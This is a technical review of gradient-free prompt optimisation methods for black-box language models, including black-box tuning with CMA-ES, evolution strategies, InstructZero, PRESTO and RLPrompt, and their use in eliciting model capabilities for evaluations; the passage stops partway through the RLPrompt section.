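# Gradient-free prompt optimisation against black-box language models, and its use for eliciting capabilities

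## What it means to optimise a prompt for a model one can only query

A language model is a program that takes text and continues it. The prompt is the part of that text that someone adds to steer the continuation, such as an instruction before a question. Prompt optimisation is the search for the prompt that makes a given model do a given task best, without changing the model.

People optimising a prompt often cannot look inside the model, because a company runs it on its own machines and lets outsiders only send and receive text. They have to try a prompt, score the answers and try another. This search is gradient-free because it uses only the scores, not the derivatives, or gradients, that engineers use to train neural networks.

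Changing only the prompt can make a model much more accurate. In *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) had RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, sort encyclopedia entries into 14 topics. The model got 41% right with a short handwritten template and 88% with a prompt found by their search method, black-box tuning. Its weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) were unchanged. Part of the gain came from the few hundred labelled entries that the search used and the handwritten template did not. But labelled entries don't always help. When the researchers pasted up to 32 of them into the input, accuracy fell to 35%.

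### From text to logits

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a token is about four characters long, so 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. Each token has an index, which picks out one row of a large table inside the model. That row is the token's embedding, a vector, or list of numbers (1,024 of them in RoBERTa-large). From this point on, the model computes only with vectors. It also accepts vectors that are not in the table, as long as they have the right length, according to *Prompt Embedding Inputs* in the documentation for vLLM, which is software that runs language models.

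The model outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw score that is higher the more likely the token is to come next. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. To generate text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. For classification, the experimenter can skip the sampling, pick a word to stand for each class and compare the words' logits. To classify a film review, for example, the experimenter adds "It was" and a blank after the review and checks whether "great" or "bad" has the higher logit in the blank.

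### The objective

Call the frozen model whose prompt is under search the target model, and write it $M$. A task supplies items $x$ with correct answers $y$, from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a scoring rule $s$ compares the model's output with the answer. The problem is then

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} S(p), \qquad S(p) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s\big(M(p,x),\,y\big)\big],$$

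where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts the search may choose from. The weights sit inside $M$ and stay fixed, so $p$ is the only thing that varies. If the model draws its answers at random, the expectation runs over those draws as well. Cai, Huang and He (2026), in *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*, state the problem in nearly this form, except that they minimise an expected loss. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPROMPT*, a method that trains a small network to produce prompts, maximise a reward.

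A search estimates $S(p)$ by averaging scores over a small sample of items, because $S(p)$ itself can't be computed. Each score in the average requires one rollout, which is one run of the target model on one item under one prompt. All three groups used 16 training examples per class. The prompt that scores highest on such a small sample does so partly by luck, so the score to report is its score on fresh items.

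Cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right label, can show improvements in a prompt that accuracy misses. Accuracy scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the right label for a review is "great", and under one prompt the logits for "great" and "bad" are 0.4 and 1.0. Softmax over the two words gives "great" a probability of 0.35. Under a second prompt the logits are 0.9 and 1.0, and the probability is 0.48. The second prompt is closer to working, but accuracy is 0 both times, while cross-entropy falls from 1.04 to 0.74. With 32 training items, accuracy can take only 33 different values, so a search that relies on it will often find prompts tied. Sun and colleagues tried both rules and found cross-entropy significantly better. Deng and colleagues likewise base their reward on the gap between the probability of the right label and that of its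 strongest rival. Both methods therefore need label probabilities, which chatbot users never get.

### Performance, capability and elicitation

$S(p)$ is the model's performance under the prompt $p$. The model's capability is what it can do on the task when given a suitable input, whether or not any particular prompt brings that out. Elicitation means trying to get the model to show that capability in a test, and prompt search is one way to do this.

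When a model fails an evaluator's test of a dangerous skill, the result applies only to the prompts the evaluator tried. A user who finds a better prompt may still elicit the skill. The more a better prompt could raise the score, the weaker a low score is as grounds for releasing the model.

The same RoBERTa-large model scored both 41% and 88% on the encyclopedia task, so the lower figure alone would have badly understated what it can do. Sun and colleagues also retrained all the model's weights on the same few examples and reached 98%. This result is harder to interpret, because retraining may bring out an ability the model already had or teach it a new one, and the retrained model is, strictly speaking, a different model.

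### Three levels of access

"Black-box access" means access through queries only, without weights or gradients. The phrase covers at least three quite different situations.

- **Vectors in, logits out.** The searcher can send any sequence of vectors as a prompt and gets back the raw scores.
- **Text in, token probabilities out.** The prompt must consist of real tokens, but the reply includes log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) for the chosen token and usually for a few of its closest rivals. This is enough to compute a fine-grained score, provided the label words are among them.
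- **Text in, text out.** The reply is the answer and nothing else.

An outsider who tests the strongest commercial models in late 2026 can mostly see only the text they return. OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response* lists text, images and files as inputs and log-probabilities as an optional output. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, developers must drop the request for log-probabilities unless they switch off reasoning, the working-out that a model generates before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that switches it off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but an evaluator who uses it is measuring a model without its reasoning, which is a poor way to find out the most the model can do.

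Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets developers call Claude models with OpenAI's software. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities, always leaves the field for them in the reply empty, and returns exactly one answer per request.

Google seems to have removed log-probabilities from its newest Gemini models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, introduced them for the Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. About a year later, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's forum whether their absence from those two models was a bug or a decision. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. A forum reply is weak evidence, and this one covers only the 3.X series, but Google Cloud's page on generation parameters has also dropped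 its section on log-probabilities.

Text-only access also makes scores noisy. Temperature controls how random a model's draws are, and at 0 the model always or almost always picks the most likely token. Anthropic's compatibility layer rejects any temperature below 1 for recent Claude models, and the latest Gemini models ignore the setting, according to a code example from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. The same prompt can therefore succeed on an item in one run and fail on it in the next. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring every prompt on all the training items at once from logits, which gave the same prompt the same score every time. If a text-only evaluator uses 100 items and the model answers each correctly with probability 0.6, measured accuracy will vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and two prompts that truly differ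 by 3 points will often be ranked in the wrong order. Repeated sampling reduces the noise, but every extra draw requires another rollout.

### Continuous prompts and the missing interface

A discrete prompt consists of tokens from the model's vocabulary, and may or may not be readable. A continuous prompt, also called a soft prompt, is a sequence of vectors that replaces word embeddings and need not correspond to any words. Every discrete prompt is also a continuous one, since its tokens have embeddings, so for a fixed length and a fixed set of items, the best continuous prompt scores at least as well as the best discrete prompt.

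Nobody can type a continuous prompt into a chat window, because no string of words produces its vectors. It needs an interface that accepts vectors, and the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces described above do not. As Deng and colleagues point out, it also doesn't carry over to other models, whereas a discrete prompt is just text that anyone can try on any model.

vLLM does, if the operator switches the feature on. (Its developers advise doing so only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the engine.) But vLLM is software for people who run models themselves. They have the weights on their own disks, and whoever has the weights can compute the gradients too. The interface that gradient-free search over continuous prompts requires is thus found mainly in the places where one could do without gradient-free search.

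Sun and colleagues motivated their work with GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a service, and assumed an interface that takes a continuous prompt and returns logits. But they ran their experiments on RoBERTa-large, on a single graphics card of their own, and used the model's gradients for the rival methods in the comparison. Four years later, Cai and colleagues also used downloadable models. They computed gradients to study the shape of the problem but did not let their search methods use them.

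In this literature, "black box" describes a rule that experimenters impose on the optimiser, although they can usually see inside the model themselves. Searching without gradients has two advantages even when gradients are available. It takes less memory, because the model only has to run forwards. On a sentiment task, Sun and colleagues measured 3.0 gigabytes on the server for their search and 5.3 for gradient-based tuning of the same kind of prompt. A gradient-free search can also use a score that has no useful derivative, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

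The term would be literally true only if the holder of the weights let someone who lacks them send vectors to the model. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a server that accepts embeddings computed by the customer's applications, so that sensitive text never leaves the customer's side. An AI company could give an outside evaluator similar access without handing over the model. Otherwise, an evaluator of a closed model can search only over text, and findings about continuous prompts concern only open models.

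### How large the two spaces are

A vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens allows $|V|^T$ discrete prompts of $T$ tokens. Deng and colleagues searched for prompts of two and of five tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, there are 2.5 billion two-token prompts, which a machine scoring a thousand per second could test in a month. There are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token prompts, which would take the same machine ten trillion years. A written instruction of 100 tokens is one of some $10^{470}$ possibilities. Most of these are gibberish, but excluding gibberish could discard good prompts, because Deng and colleagues found that their search often favoured it. The search also has no slope to follow, because tokens with neighbouring numbers, such as 4,000 and 4,001, may be unrelated.

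Searching for a prompt in continuous space is difficult because the space has so many dimensions. A prompt of fifty tokens, each represented by 1,024 numbers, is a single point in a space of 51,200 dimensions. Gradient-free methods slow down as dimensions are added, and Cai and colleagues note that people seldom use modern ones above 10,000. They slow down because each query returns only a score, which is one number, whereas a gradient gives the slope along all 51,200 dimensions at once. Estimating the gradient from scores by nudging each coordinate in turn would take 51,201 evaluations for a single step, while Sun and colleagues allowed 8,000 for their whole search.

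## Evolution strategies over continuous prompt vectors

Black-box tuning, which scored the 88% on encyclopedia entries, optimises 500 numbers instead of the 51,200 in a fifty-token prompt. A fixed random matrix turns those 500 numbers into a full-sized prompt. The search uses an evolution strategy, which samples candidates around a mean, keeps the best and moves the mean towards them.

### How black-box tuning works

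Sun and colleagues first draw 50 tokens at random from the vocabulary and look up their embeddings. Laid end to end, these make an initial prompt $p_0$ of 51,200 numbers. Then they fill a matrix $A$, with 51,200 rows and 500 columns, with random numbers. Both stay fixed from then on. The search varies only a vector $z$ of 500 numbers, each between −5 and 5, and the prompt is

$$p = p_0 + Az.$$

Changing one entry of $z$ shifts all 51,200 numbers of the prompt, in a random pattern specific to that entry. When every entry is zero, the prompt is just the 50 random tokens.

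To score a $z$, the program computes $p_0 + Az$ and puts the resulting 50 vectors in front of every training text. The texts keep their handwritten template, so a film review still ends in "It was" and a blank. The model returns the logits of the label words for the blank, and the program averages the cross-entropy over the training texts. The optimiser receives only this average and proposes another $z$. Sun and colleagues count each scoring of a prompt as one call, although it takes one rollout per training text.

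### One generation of CMA-ES

The optimiser is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It keeps a normal distribution over $z$ and draws its candidates from it:

$$z_i \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C).$$

*Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) describes the mean $m$ as the current estimate of the best $z$. The step size $\sigma$ sets how far the candidates fall from the mean. The covariance matrix $C$ sets the shape of the cloud of candidates. Its diagonal entries control how widely each coordinate varies, and its off-diagonal entries control which coordinates vary together. $C$ starts as the identity matrix, so the cloud is initially round.

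Suppose $z$ has only two coordinates, the mean is $(0, 0)$, the step size is 1, and the algorithm draws four candidates. The model's logits give them these losses:

| Candidate | Loss |
|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.52 |
| (0.9, 0.7) | 0.58 |
| (−0.4, 1.1) | 0.71 |
| (−1.2, −0.6) | 0.80 |

The algorithm keeps the better half and averages it, so the new mean is $(1.2, 0.6)$. (In practice CMA-ES gives better candidates more weight. Equal weights keep the arithmetic short.)

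Next comes the covariance. The algorithm takes each survivor's step from the old mean, multiplies the step by its own transpose to get a 2 × 2 matrix, and averages the two matrices:

$$C_{\text{new}} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}2.25 & 0.75\\ 0.75 & 0.25\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0.81 & 0.63\\ 0.63 & 0.49\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.53 & 0.69\\ 0.69 & 0.37\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two steps are thin evidence, so the algorithm mixes only a little of this into the old matrix. With one fifth new and four fifths old, the result is

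$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1.11 & 0.14\\ 0.14 & 0.87\end{pmatrix}.$$

Because the off-diagonal entries are positive, the next candidates will tend to raise both coordinates together or lower both together. The cloud is now about 20% longer in the direction the mean moved than across it. The full algorithm also stretches the cloud along the recent path of the mean.

That path also sets the step size. The mean has just moved 1.34 units. If the algorithm had picked two candidates at random, the mean would have moved about 0.89 units on average, so the step size increases slightly. CMA-ES makes this comparison using the evolution path, a running sum of recent moves. If the moves keep pointing the same way, the path is long and larger steps would cover the distance sooner. If they cancel out, the mean is jumping back and forth and the step size should shrink, as *A parallel implementation of the covariance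 matrix adaptation evolution strategy* (2018) explains.

Black-box tuning does the same with 500 coordinates and 20 candidates per generation, so 8,000 calls pay for 400 generations.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates. In the example, losses of 5, 6, 7 and 8 would have led to the same new mean. Accuracy produces ties, which leave CMA-ES with little ranking information. Sun and colleagues compared training signals on film reviews and news articles, using 64 examples per class, and found that accuracy did much worse than cross-entropy. Hinge loss, which penalises a prompt unless the right label's logit exceeds every other label's by at least 2, did almost as well as cross-entropy.

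### What the projection saves, and what it assumes

The covariance matrix has 250,000 entries for 500 coordinates, but it would have 2.6 billion for 51,200. That is about seven times the number of weights in RoBERTa-large, and the entries would take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Standard CMA-ES must also factorise the matrix to draw candidates. The computation this requires grows with the cube of the dimension, so it would be about a million times greater for 51,200 coordinates than for 500. Even with unlimited computing power, 8,000 scores would be far too few to estimate 2.6 billion entries.

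The drawback is that most prompts become unreachable. The search is confined to a 500-dimensional slice of the 51,200-dimensional prompt space. $A$ determines this slice without regard to which prompts work well, so the search will succeed only if the slice happens to contain good ones.

Sun and colleagues expected this because of research on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of free parameters with which a problem can still be solved about as well as in the full space. In 2021, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues had shown that tuning a few hundred numbers, projected at random onto all of RoBERTa's weights, could achieve 90% of the performance of full tuning. Sun and colleagues applied this finding about weights to prompts without measuring the dimension of the prompt space itself. They did compare subspaces of different sizes on development data, where 200 dimensions worked best for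 film reviews and 500 for news topics. With 100 dimensions, it was hard for the subspace to include a good solution, and with 1,000 the prompts tended to do worse on new texts.

### The results of 2022

The experiment used RoBERTa-large on seven tasks, with 16 training examples per class. Black-box tuning, which uses no gradients, seemed to beat two gradient-based methods. It averaged 83.9, against 74.4 for prompt tuning, which adjusts the same kind of continuous prompt with gradients, and 78.9 for tuning all the weights.

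But Sun and colleagues did use gradients to set the starting point for three of the seven tasks. These tasks ask about a pair of sentences, for example whether one follows from the other. Sun and colleagues replaced the random $p_0$ with a prompt they had trained by gradient descent on MNLI, a large public dataset of such pairs. They gave prompt tuning the same starting point, but not full tuning. The published paper also gives results without this trained prompt, and they look quite different. In this table, the averages for the two groups of tasks are computed from the paper's scores.

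| Method | Four single-text tasks | Three sentence-pair tasks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten template | 71.9 | 50.0 | 62.6 |
| Prompt tuning (gradients) | 75.5 | 47.5 | 63.5 |
| Prompt tuning, pre-trained start on pairs | 75.5 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| Black-box tuning | 87.6 | 53.6 | 73.0 |
| Black-box tuning, pre-trained start on pairs | 87.6 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| Full tuning | 90.4 | 63.5 | 78.9 |

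Without the pre-trained prompt, black-box tuning scores 73.0, compared with 78.9 for full tuning. On the sentence-pair tasks, it improves on the handwritten template by less than 4 points. The pre-trained prompt helped most on SNLI, where it raised accuracy from 47% to 84%. SNLI uses the same task as MNLI, so pre-training had already given the prompt much of what it needed before the evolution strategy began.

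Black-box tuning still leads prompt tuning, 73.0 to 63.5, but prompt tuning was a weak baseline. On Yelp reviews it reached 61%, while the handwritten template it also used gets 90% with no training. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient descent overfits, fitting the quirks of a few examples and doing worse on new ones. With 64 examples per class, the results were more even. Gradient descent reduced the training loss faster than black-box tuning, and did slightly worse on film reviews but better on news topics. Black-box tuning's advantage therefore probably depends a good deal on the tiny training sets.

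*BBTv2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by an overlapping group, reports that the 14-class encyclopedia task didn't converge in 8,000 calls, the budget for the other tasks, and that the 88% accuracy took 20,000. With 8,000 calls, accuracy on the task was 80%, and the average over the seven tasks fell to 71.9.

### Prompts at every layer

BBTv2 was designed to work without a pre-trained starting prompt. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers, and BBTv2 adds 50 prompt vectors at each of them instead of only at the input, for a total of 1.2 million numbers. Each layer has its own random matrix and its own search over 500 numbers, and BBTv2 searches the layers one at a time, from the bottom up.

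BBTv2 splits the problem by layer because each layer adds its output to its input, which makes the final result a sum with one term per layer. This justification is loose, since each term still depends on the layers below it. BBTv2 nevertheless averaged 79.0 in 8,000 calls without using any gradients, level with full tuning at 78.9. Accuracy rose from 80% to 94% on the encyclopedia task and from 47% to 57% on SNLI.

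Sun, He and colleagues also found that black-box tuning depended on how they filled the random matrix. When they kept the original way of filling it and switched the model to BERT or BART, the search found prompts that classified every training review correctly but barely improved accuracy on the development reviews. They fixed this by scaling the random numbers so that the projected prompts had the same spread as the model's word embeddings.

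BBTv2 needs even more access than its predecessor because the searcher must insert vectors between the model's layers. The BBTv2 paper tests the method only with noise-free scores and leaves noisy scores to other optimisers.

### Is the space of prompts really low-dimensional?

Four years after black-box tuning, Cai and colleagues tested the assumption behind it. They drew 5,000 random prompts and computed the gradient of the loss at each, which is the direction in which a small change to the prompt would alter the loss fastest. If these directions lie on a surface of few dimensions, a search might need to consider only a small part of the space rather than all of it.

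To estimate the dimension of that surface, they looked at how the distances from each gradient to its nearest neighbours grow. On a line, doubling the radius around a point takes in twice as many neighbours. On a plane it takes in four times as many, and in $n$ dimensions $2^n$ times as many. In high dimensions, then, a tiny increase in radius brings in a crowd, and the nearest neighbour is hardly closer than the twentieth. The estimator works backwards from this. If $T_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at one point is

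$$\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right)^{-1},$$

and Cai and colleagues averaged it over the points. They used RoBERTa-large and seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests.

The estimate levelled off at about 250 dimensions on these tasks, even as the prompts grew from 5 tokens to 100, or from 5,120 dimensions to 102,400. Such estimates tend to come out too low when the true dimension is high and the sample is limited, so the figure of 250 is only rough. The better evidence for a low-dimensional structure is that the estimate did not grow in proportion to prompt length.

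A random projection can fail even if the good directions lie on a low-dimensional surface, because that surface may be curved. The Earth's surface is two-dimensional, but a flat sheet pushed through the globe at random meets it only in a circle. Similarly, a random flat slice of 500 dimensions could miss most of a curved surface of 250 dimensions.

To check, Cai and colleagues shortened the prompt to 5 tokens, so that ordinary CMA-ES was just able to search the full space of 5,120 dimensions. They ran it in the full space and in a random 500-dimensional subspace, from the same starting prompt and with 10,000 evaluations each. The full-space search reached a lower training loss on all seven tasks. On QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, the loss was 0.007 in the full space and 0.031 in the subspace. On MNLI, it was 0.248 and 0.274, respectively.

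This is consistent, but the differences are small in practice. A loss of 0.031 corresponds to a probability of about 97% for the right label, and a loss of 0.007 to about 99%. Both searches had nearly memorised the 32 QQP training examples.

Cai and colleagues also found that the slice search ended about as far from the starting prompt as the full-space search did, so the projection had not shortened the distance travelled. The two final prompts were about 1.4 times that distance apart. They take this to mean that improving the slice's solution afterwards could take more work than searching the full space from the start. A simpler explanation is that the two searches moved in unrelated directions. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, and two equally long steps at right angles end 1.41 times their length apart. The distances are therefore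 consistent with good prompts lying in many directions and each search finding a different one.

### Searching the full space with a faster step-size rule

Full CMA-ES is infeasible for 50-token prompts, so Cai and colleagues drop the covariance matrix. They sample candidates from an isotropic Gaussian, which needs only a mean and a step size, so computation grows linearly with the dimension rather than quadratically.

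They try two such strategies. The (1+1)-ES keeps a single prompt, makes one random variation of it per step and accepts the variation if it is better. It adjusts its step size according to how often variations succeed, aiming for about one in five. SaES, for self-adaptive evolution strategy, draws a whole population. Each candidate first mutates the step size and then uses the mutated value to take its own step:

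$$\sigma_i = \sigma\, e^{\delta_i/\tau}, \qquad x_i = x + \sigma_i u_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is a standard normal number and $u_i$ a vector of them. The algorithm then averages the prompts and the step sizes of the best candidates. A step size that suits the problem tends to produce good prompts, so it survives along with them.

The damping factor $\tau$ controls how fast the step size can change. Its textbook value is $\sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For 51,200 dimensions that is 320, so a typical mutation changes the step size by 0.3%. Even if every generation changed it by that much in the same direction, a tenfold change would take more than 700 generations. A search with 5,000 evaluations and 20 candidates per generation has only 250 generations.

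Cai and colleagues propose using the intrinsic dimension in the formula instead of the full one, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. They set it to 500, to match black-box tuning, which gives $\tau = \sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ and a typical change of 3%. Test scores were stable for settings above about 250, so the exact value doesn't seem to matter much.

With this rule, SaES came close to black-box tuning's training loss on most tasks within 5,000 evaluations, while the standard version often failed to converge. The (1+1)-ES's loss dropped fast but then got stuck on some tasks, because it keeps only one prompt instead of a population.

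The gain disappeared on fresh items. SaES with the new rule scored below black-box tuning on five of the seven tasks, matched it on one and beat it on one. It also scored below standard SaES on five. The faster search had mostly become better at fitting the 16 training examples per class.

Different search algorithms rarely get the same score to two decimal places, but several did here. On MNLI, four searches averaged 46.42 with a spread of 1.28 between runs, and on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, five scored exactly 77.33 with no spread. Choosing the final prompt on a small validation set may have repeatedly returned the starting prompt, or one that gives the same answers. If so, the search added nothing on those tasks.

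### The confidence term

To reduce the overfitting, Cai and colleagues changed the search objective. Cross-entropy over the label words compares only those words with each other. A prompt can therefore get a good loss by making "great" nine times as likely as "terrible", even if the model gives the two words a combined probability of only 1%. Such a prompt has hardly made the model treat the text as a review to be rated.

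The new loss adds a penalty for this:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{CE}} - \beta \log P(\text{label words}),$$

where $P$ is the total probability of the label words among the whole vocabulary, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.11 when "great" is the right answer. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 4.6 if the label words share 1% of the probability and 0.2 if they share 80%.

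These are the test scores on RoBERTa-large, with the best $\beta$ in brackets:

| Task | Black-box tuning | SaES, new step rule | With penalty, β = 1 | With penalty, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 88.0 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 (1) |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 77.3 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 81.4 (10) |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 51.1 | 50.9 | 54.1 | 54.1 (1) |
| MNLI (does B follow from A?) | 46.5 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 52.4 (100) |
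| RTE (does B follow from A?) | 54.3 | 53.9 | 58.6 | 58.6 (1) |
| QNLI (does the text answer the question?) | 54.3 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 59.9 (0.01) |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 (1) |

The paper's main results are in the last column, where the penalty makes SaES better than black-box tuning on every task. But Cai and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$, and the column shows the highest of the five scores for each task. The best $\beta$ ranges from 0.01 to 100 across tasks. On film reviews, $\beta = 100$ gives 77.8 instead of 90.4. An evaluator with 16 examples per class would have to choose $\beta$ without seeing the test scores. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, SaES beats black-box tuning on six tasks but does worse on QNLI, and its average lead shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.2.

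The absolute scores are also modest, and every task except film reviews remains hard for this model. Guessing gets about 50% on RTE and QNLI, which are yes-or-no questions, and 0 on CoLA, which is scored by a correlation. The MRPC results look better than they are because most of the pairs are paraphrases. MRPC is scored by F1, which combines how many paraphrases the model finds with how often its "yes" answers are right. About 68% of the pairs in the public validation set are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 81 there, about the same as the best result in the table.

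It is harder still to tell how much of the improvement comes from searching the full space. Cai and colleagues never ran black-box tuning with the penalty. They did add it to another kind of search, which estimates gradients from scores (a "zeroth-order" method). It takes a random direction $u$, moves the prompt a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along it, and sees how the loss changes:

$$g = \frac{f(x + \epsilon u) - f(x)}{\epsilon}\,u.$$

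This takes only two evaluations. Averaged over many random directions, $g$ approximates the true gradient, but any single estimate is extremely noisy because it measures the slope along only one direction. The search steps against $g$ and repeats. Without the penalty, the search lost to black-box tuning on five of seven tasks, but it won on six with the penalty, again set to its best strength for each task. So the penalty accounts for much of the improvement, and might well have helped black-box tuning too.

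On OPT-6.7B, a text-generating model about nineteen times the size of RoBERTa-large, SaES with the penalty beat black-box tuning on six of seven tasks. On film reviews, it scored 86%, compared with 81% for black-box tuning. On MNLI, both scored about 33%, which is chance level for three possible answers. The (1+1)-ES did worse than black-box tuning on five tasks, so a population seems to be worth using on a larger model.

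### Reaching a closed model through an open one

All these methods need a target model that accepts vectors. *InstructZero* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies continuous search to a closed model that accepts only text. It feeds the vectors to an open model, which writes an instruction for the closed model. The open model was Vicuna-13B, which ran on a single graphics card, and the closed model was GPT-3.5-turbo.

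The search vector has 10 numbers. A random matrix expands it into a few soft-prompt tokens, which Vicuna receives along with five worked examples of the task. Vicuna then writes an instruction to fit the examples. GPT-3.5-turbo follows this instruction on 20 validation items, and its accuracy is the vector's score. The search needs no logits from GPT-3.5-turbo.

Because the vectors have so few dimensions and scoring them is so expensive, Chen and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the vectors scored so far, then uses the model to predict the scores of untried vectors and the uncertainty of each prediction. The next vectors to try are those with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. CMA-ES plays a minor part, searching for these vectors using the statistical model's predictions, which requires no queries to the language model, and selecting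 25 at a time for scoring.

The statistical model needs a measure of how similar two vectors are. Distance alone is unreliable, because neighbouring vectors can make Vicuna write quite different instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore correct the distance measure so that two vectors count as similar if their instructions lead GPT-3.5-turbo to similar answers.

In one task, the model had to name the stronger of two animals. An early instruction asked for "the most dangerous animal in the zoo" and scored 65%. A later one asked which of two animals is stronger and scored 80%, and the last, a clumsy description of the input and output, scored 100%. InstructZero did best on all 32 tasks in a comparison with two alternatives. One was APE, in which ChatGPT proposes the instructions, and the other drew the same number of vectors at random, without optimisation. The comparison with random draws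 is more informative because both methods used the same two models and differed only in the search.

That lead did not carry over to a newer target. *PRESTO* (Chu, Lee and Kim, 2025) repeated this kind of search with Llama-3.1-8B writing the instructions and GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, as the target. Each method could test 165 instructions. On the 20 tasks reported in the main text, InstructZero was never the best and ranked behind APE on average.

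Searching through a writer model, which turns vectors into instructions, also wastes effort because many vectors produce the same instruction. From 10,000 different vectors, Llama produced only about 6,500 different instructions, and more than 1,000 vectors led to the same one. PRESTO gives an instruction's score to every vector that produces it, so 165 queries yield scores for more than 2,300 vectors. That change alone raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 59.6%, and two further refinements raised it to 62.9%. PRESTO was best or tied for best on 12 of the 20 tasks.

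Most of these tasks are simple, such as listing the animals among some words, and the writer has to guess the task from examples. A low score can mean that the instruction described the wrong task, a mistake that someone who knew the task would be unlikely to make. Tests on arithmetic word problems are more informative because they include a good handwritten prompt for comparison, "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the handwritten prompt scored 91.2% and PRESTO's scored 91.3%, a difference of about one question in 1,319. On SVAMP the scores were 93.8% and 94.0%, and a rival method matched PRESTO with the prompt "I see what you're doing there". The only visible gain was on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra questions, where the score rose from 74.0% to 77.6%.

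No published experiment seems to have fed vectors directly to a model released in 2025 or 2026 and optimised them for accuracy. In the GPT-4.1 experiments, the vectors went into Llama-3.1, a model from 2024. Researchers do still search continuous prompts directly. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) uses black-box tuning's random projection and CMA-ES to tune prompts on private data. In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) evolve prompts of about 32,000 numbers on Llama-3-70B and Mistral-Large, which are both from 2024 and far larger than RoBERTa. They search for a varied collection of good outputs rather than for the highest accuracy. GPT-4-turbo doesn't accept vectors, so they replace each evolved vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary and give the model a discrete prompt.

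## Reinforcement learning over prompt tokens and prompt-writing models

Vectors must be converted into words before a text-only model can use them. Reinforcement learning avoids this step by searching over words directly. It adjusts a policy, the probability distribution from which it draws the prompt's tokens. Policies grew from small networks that picked two to five tokens in 2022 to full language models that wrote a page of instructions by 2026.

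### Picking tokens one at a time

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action and later receives a reward. In prompt search, the state is the prompt so far and the action is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$, with trainable parameters $\theta$, gives the probability of each vocabulary token coming next. Once the prompt $z$ has $T$ tokens, the program combines it with the training texts, runs the target model and computes a reward $R(z)$. Incomplete prompts receive no reward.

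Training should raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z) R(z)$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_z R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(z) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z)\big], \qquad \log\pi_\theta(z)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid z_{<t}).$$

The target model appears only in $R(z)$, a number the program gets by querying that model. The derivative acts on $\log\pi_\theta$, so computing it requires backpropagating through the policy but not the target model. These methods are therefore gradient-free with respect to the target model, even though they train the policy by gradient descent.

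In practice the program draws a few prompts and averages $R(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)$ over them. A prompt with a high reward becomes more likely, and so does every token in it, including tokens that didn't affect the reward. A useless token turns up in bad prompts as often as in good ones, so this effect averages out, but only over many scored prompts.

### How RLPrompt works

Deng and colleagues' RLPrompt builds its policy from distilGPT-2, a frozen language model with 82 million weights. It trains only a small network of 3.1 million weights, placed just before the model's output layer. distilGPT-2 reads the prompt so far, the small network transforms the resulting vector, and the output layer turns it into probabilities for the next token. The target model can be a different model, and in the main experiments it was RoBERTa-large. Deng and colleagues discard the small network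 after training because only the prompt is needed.

They train it with soft Q-learning, which treats the network's score for each token as a forecast of the final reward and corrects the forecasts when the reward arrives. If training succeeds completely, the policy satisfies

$$\log \pi_\theta(z) = R(z) - \log Z,$$

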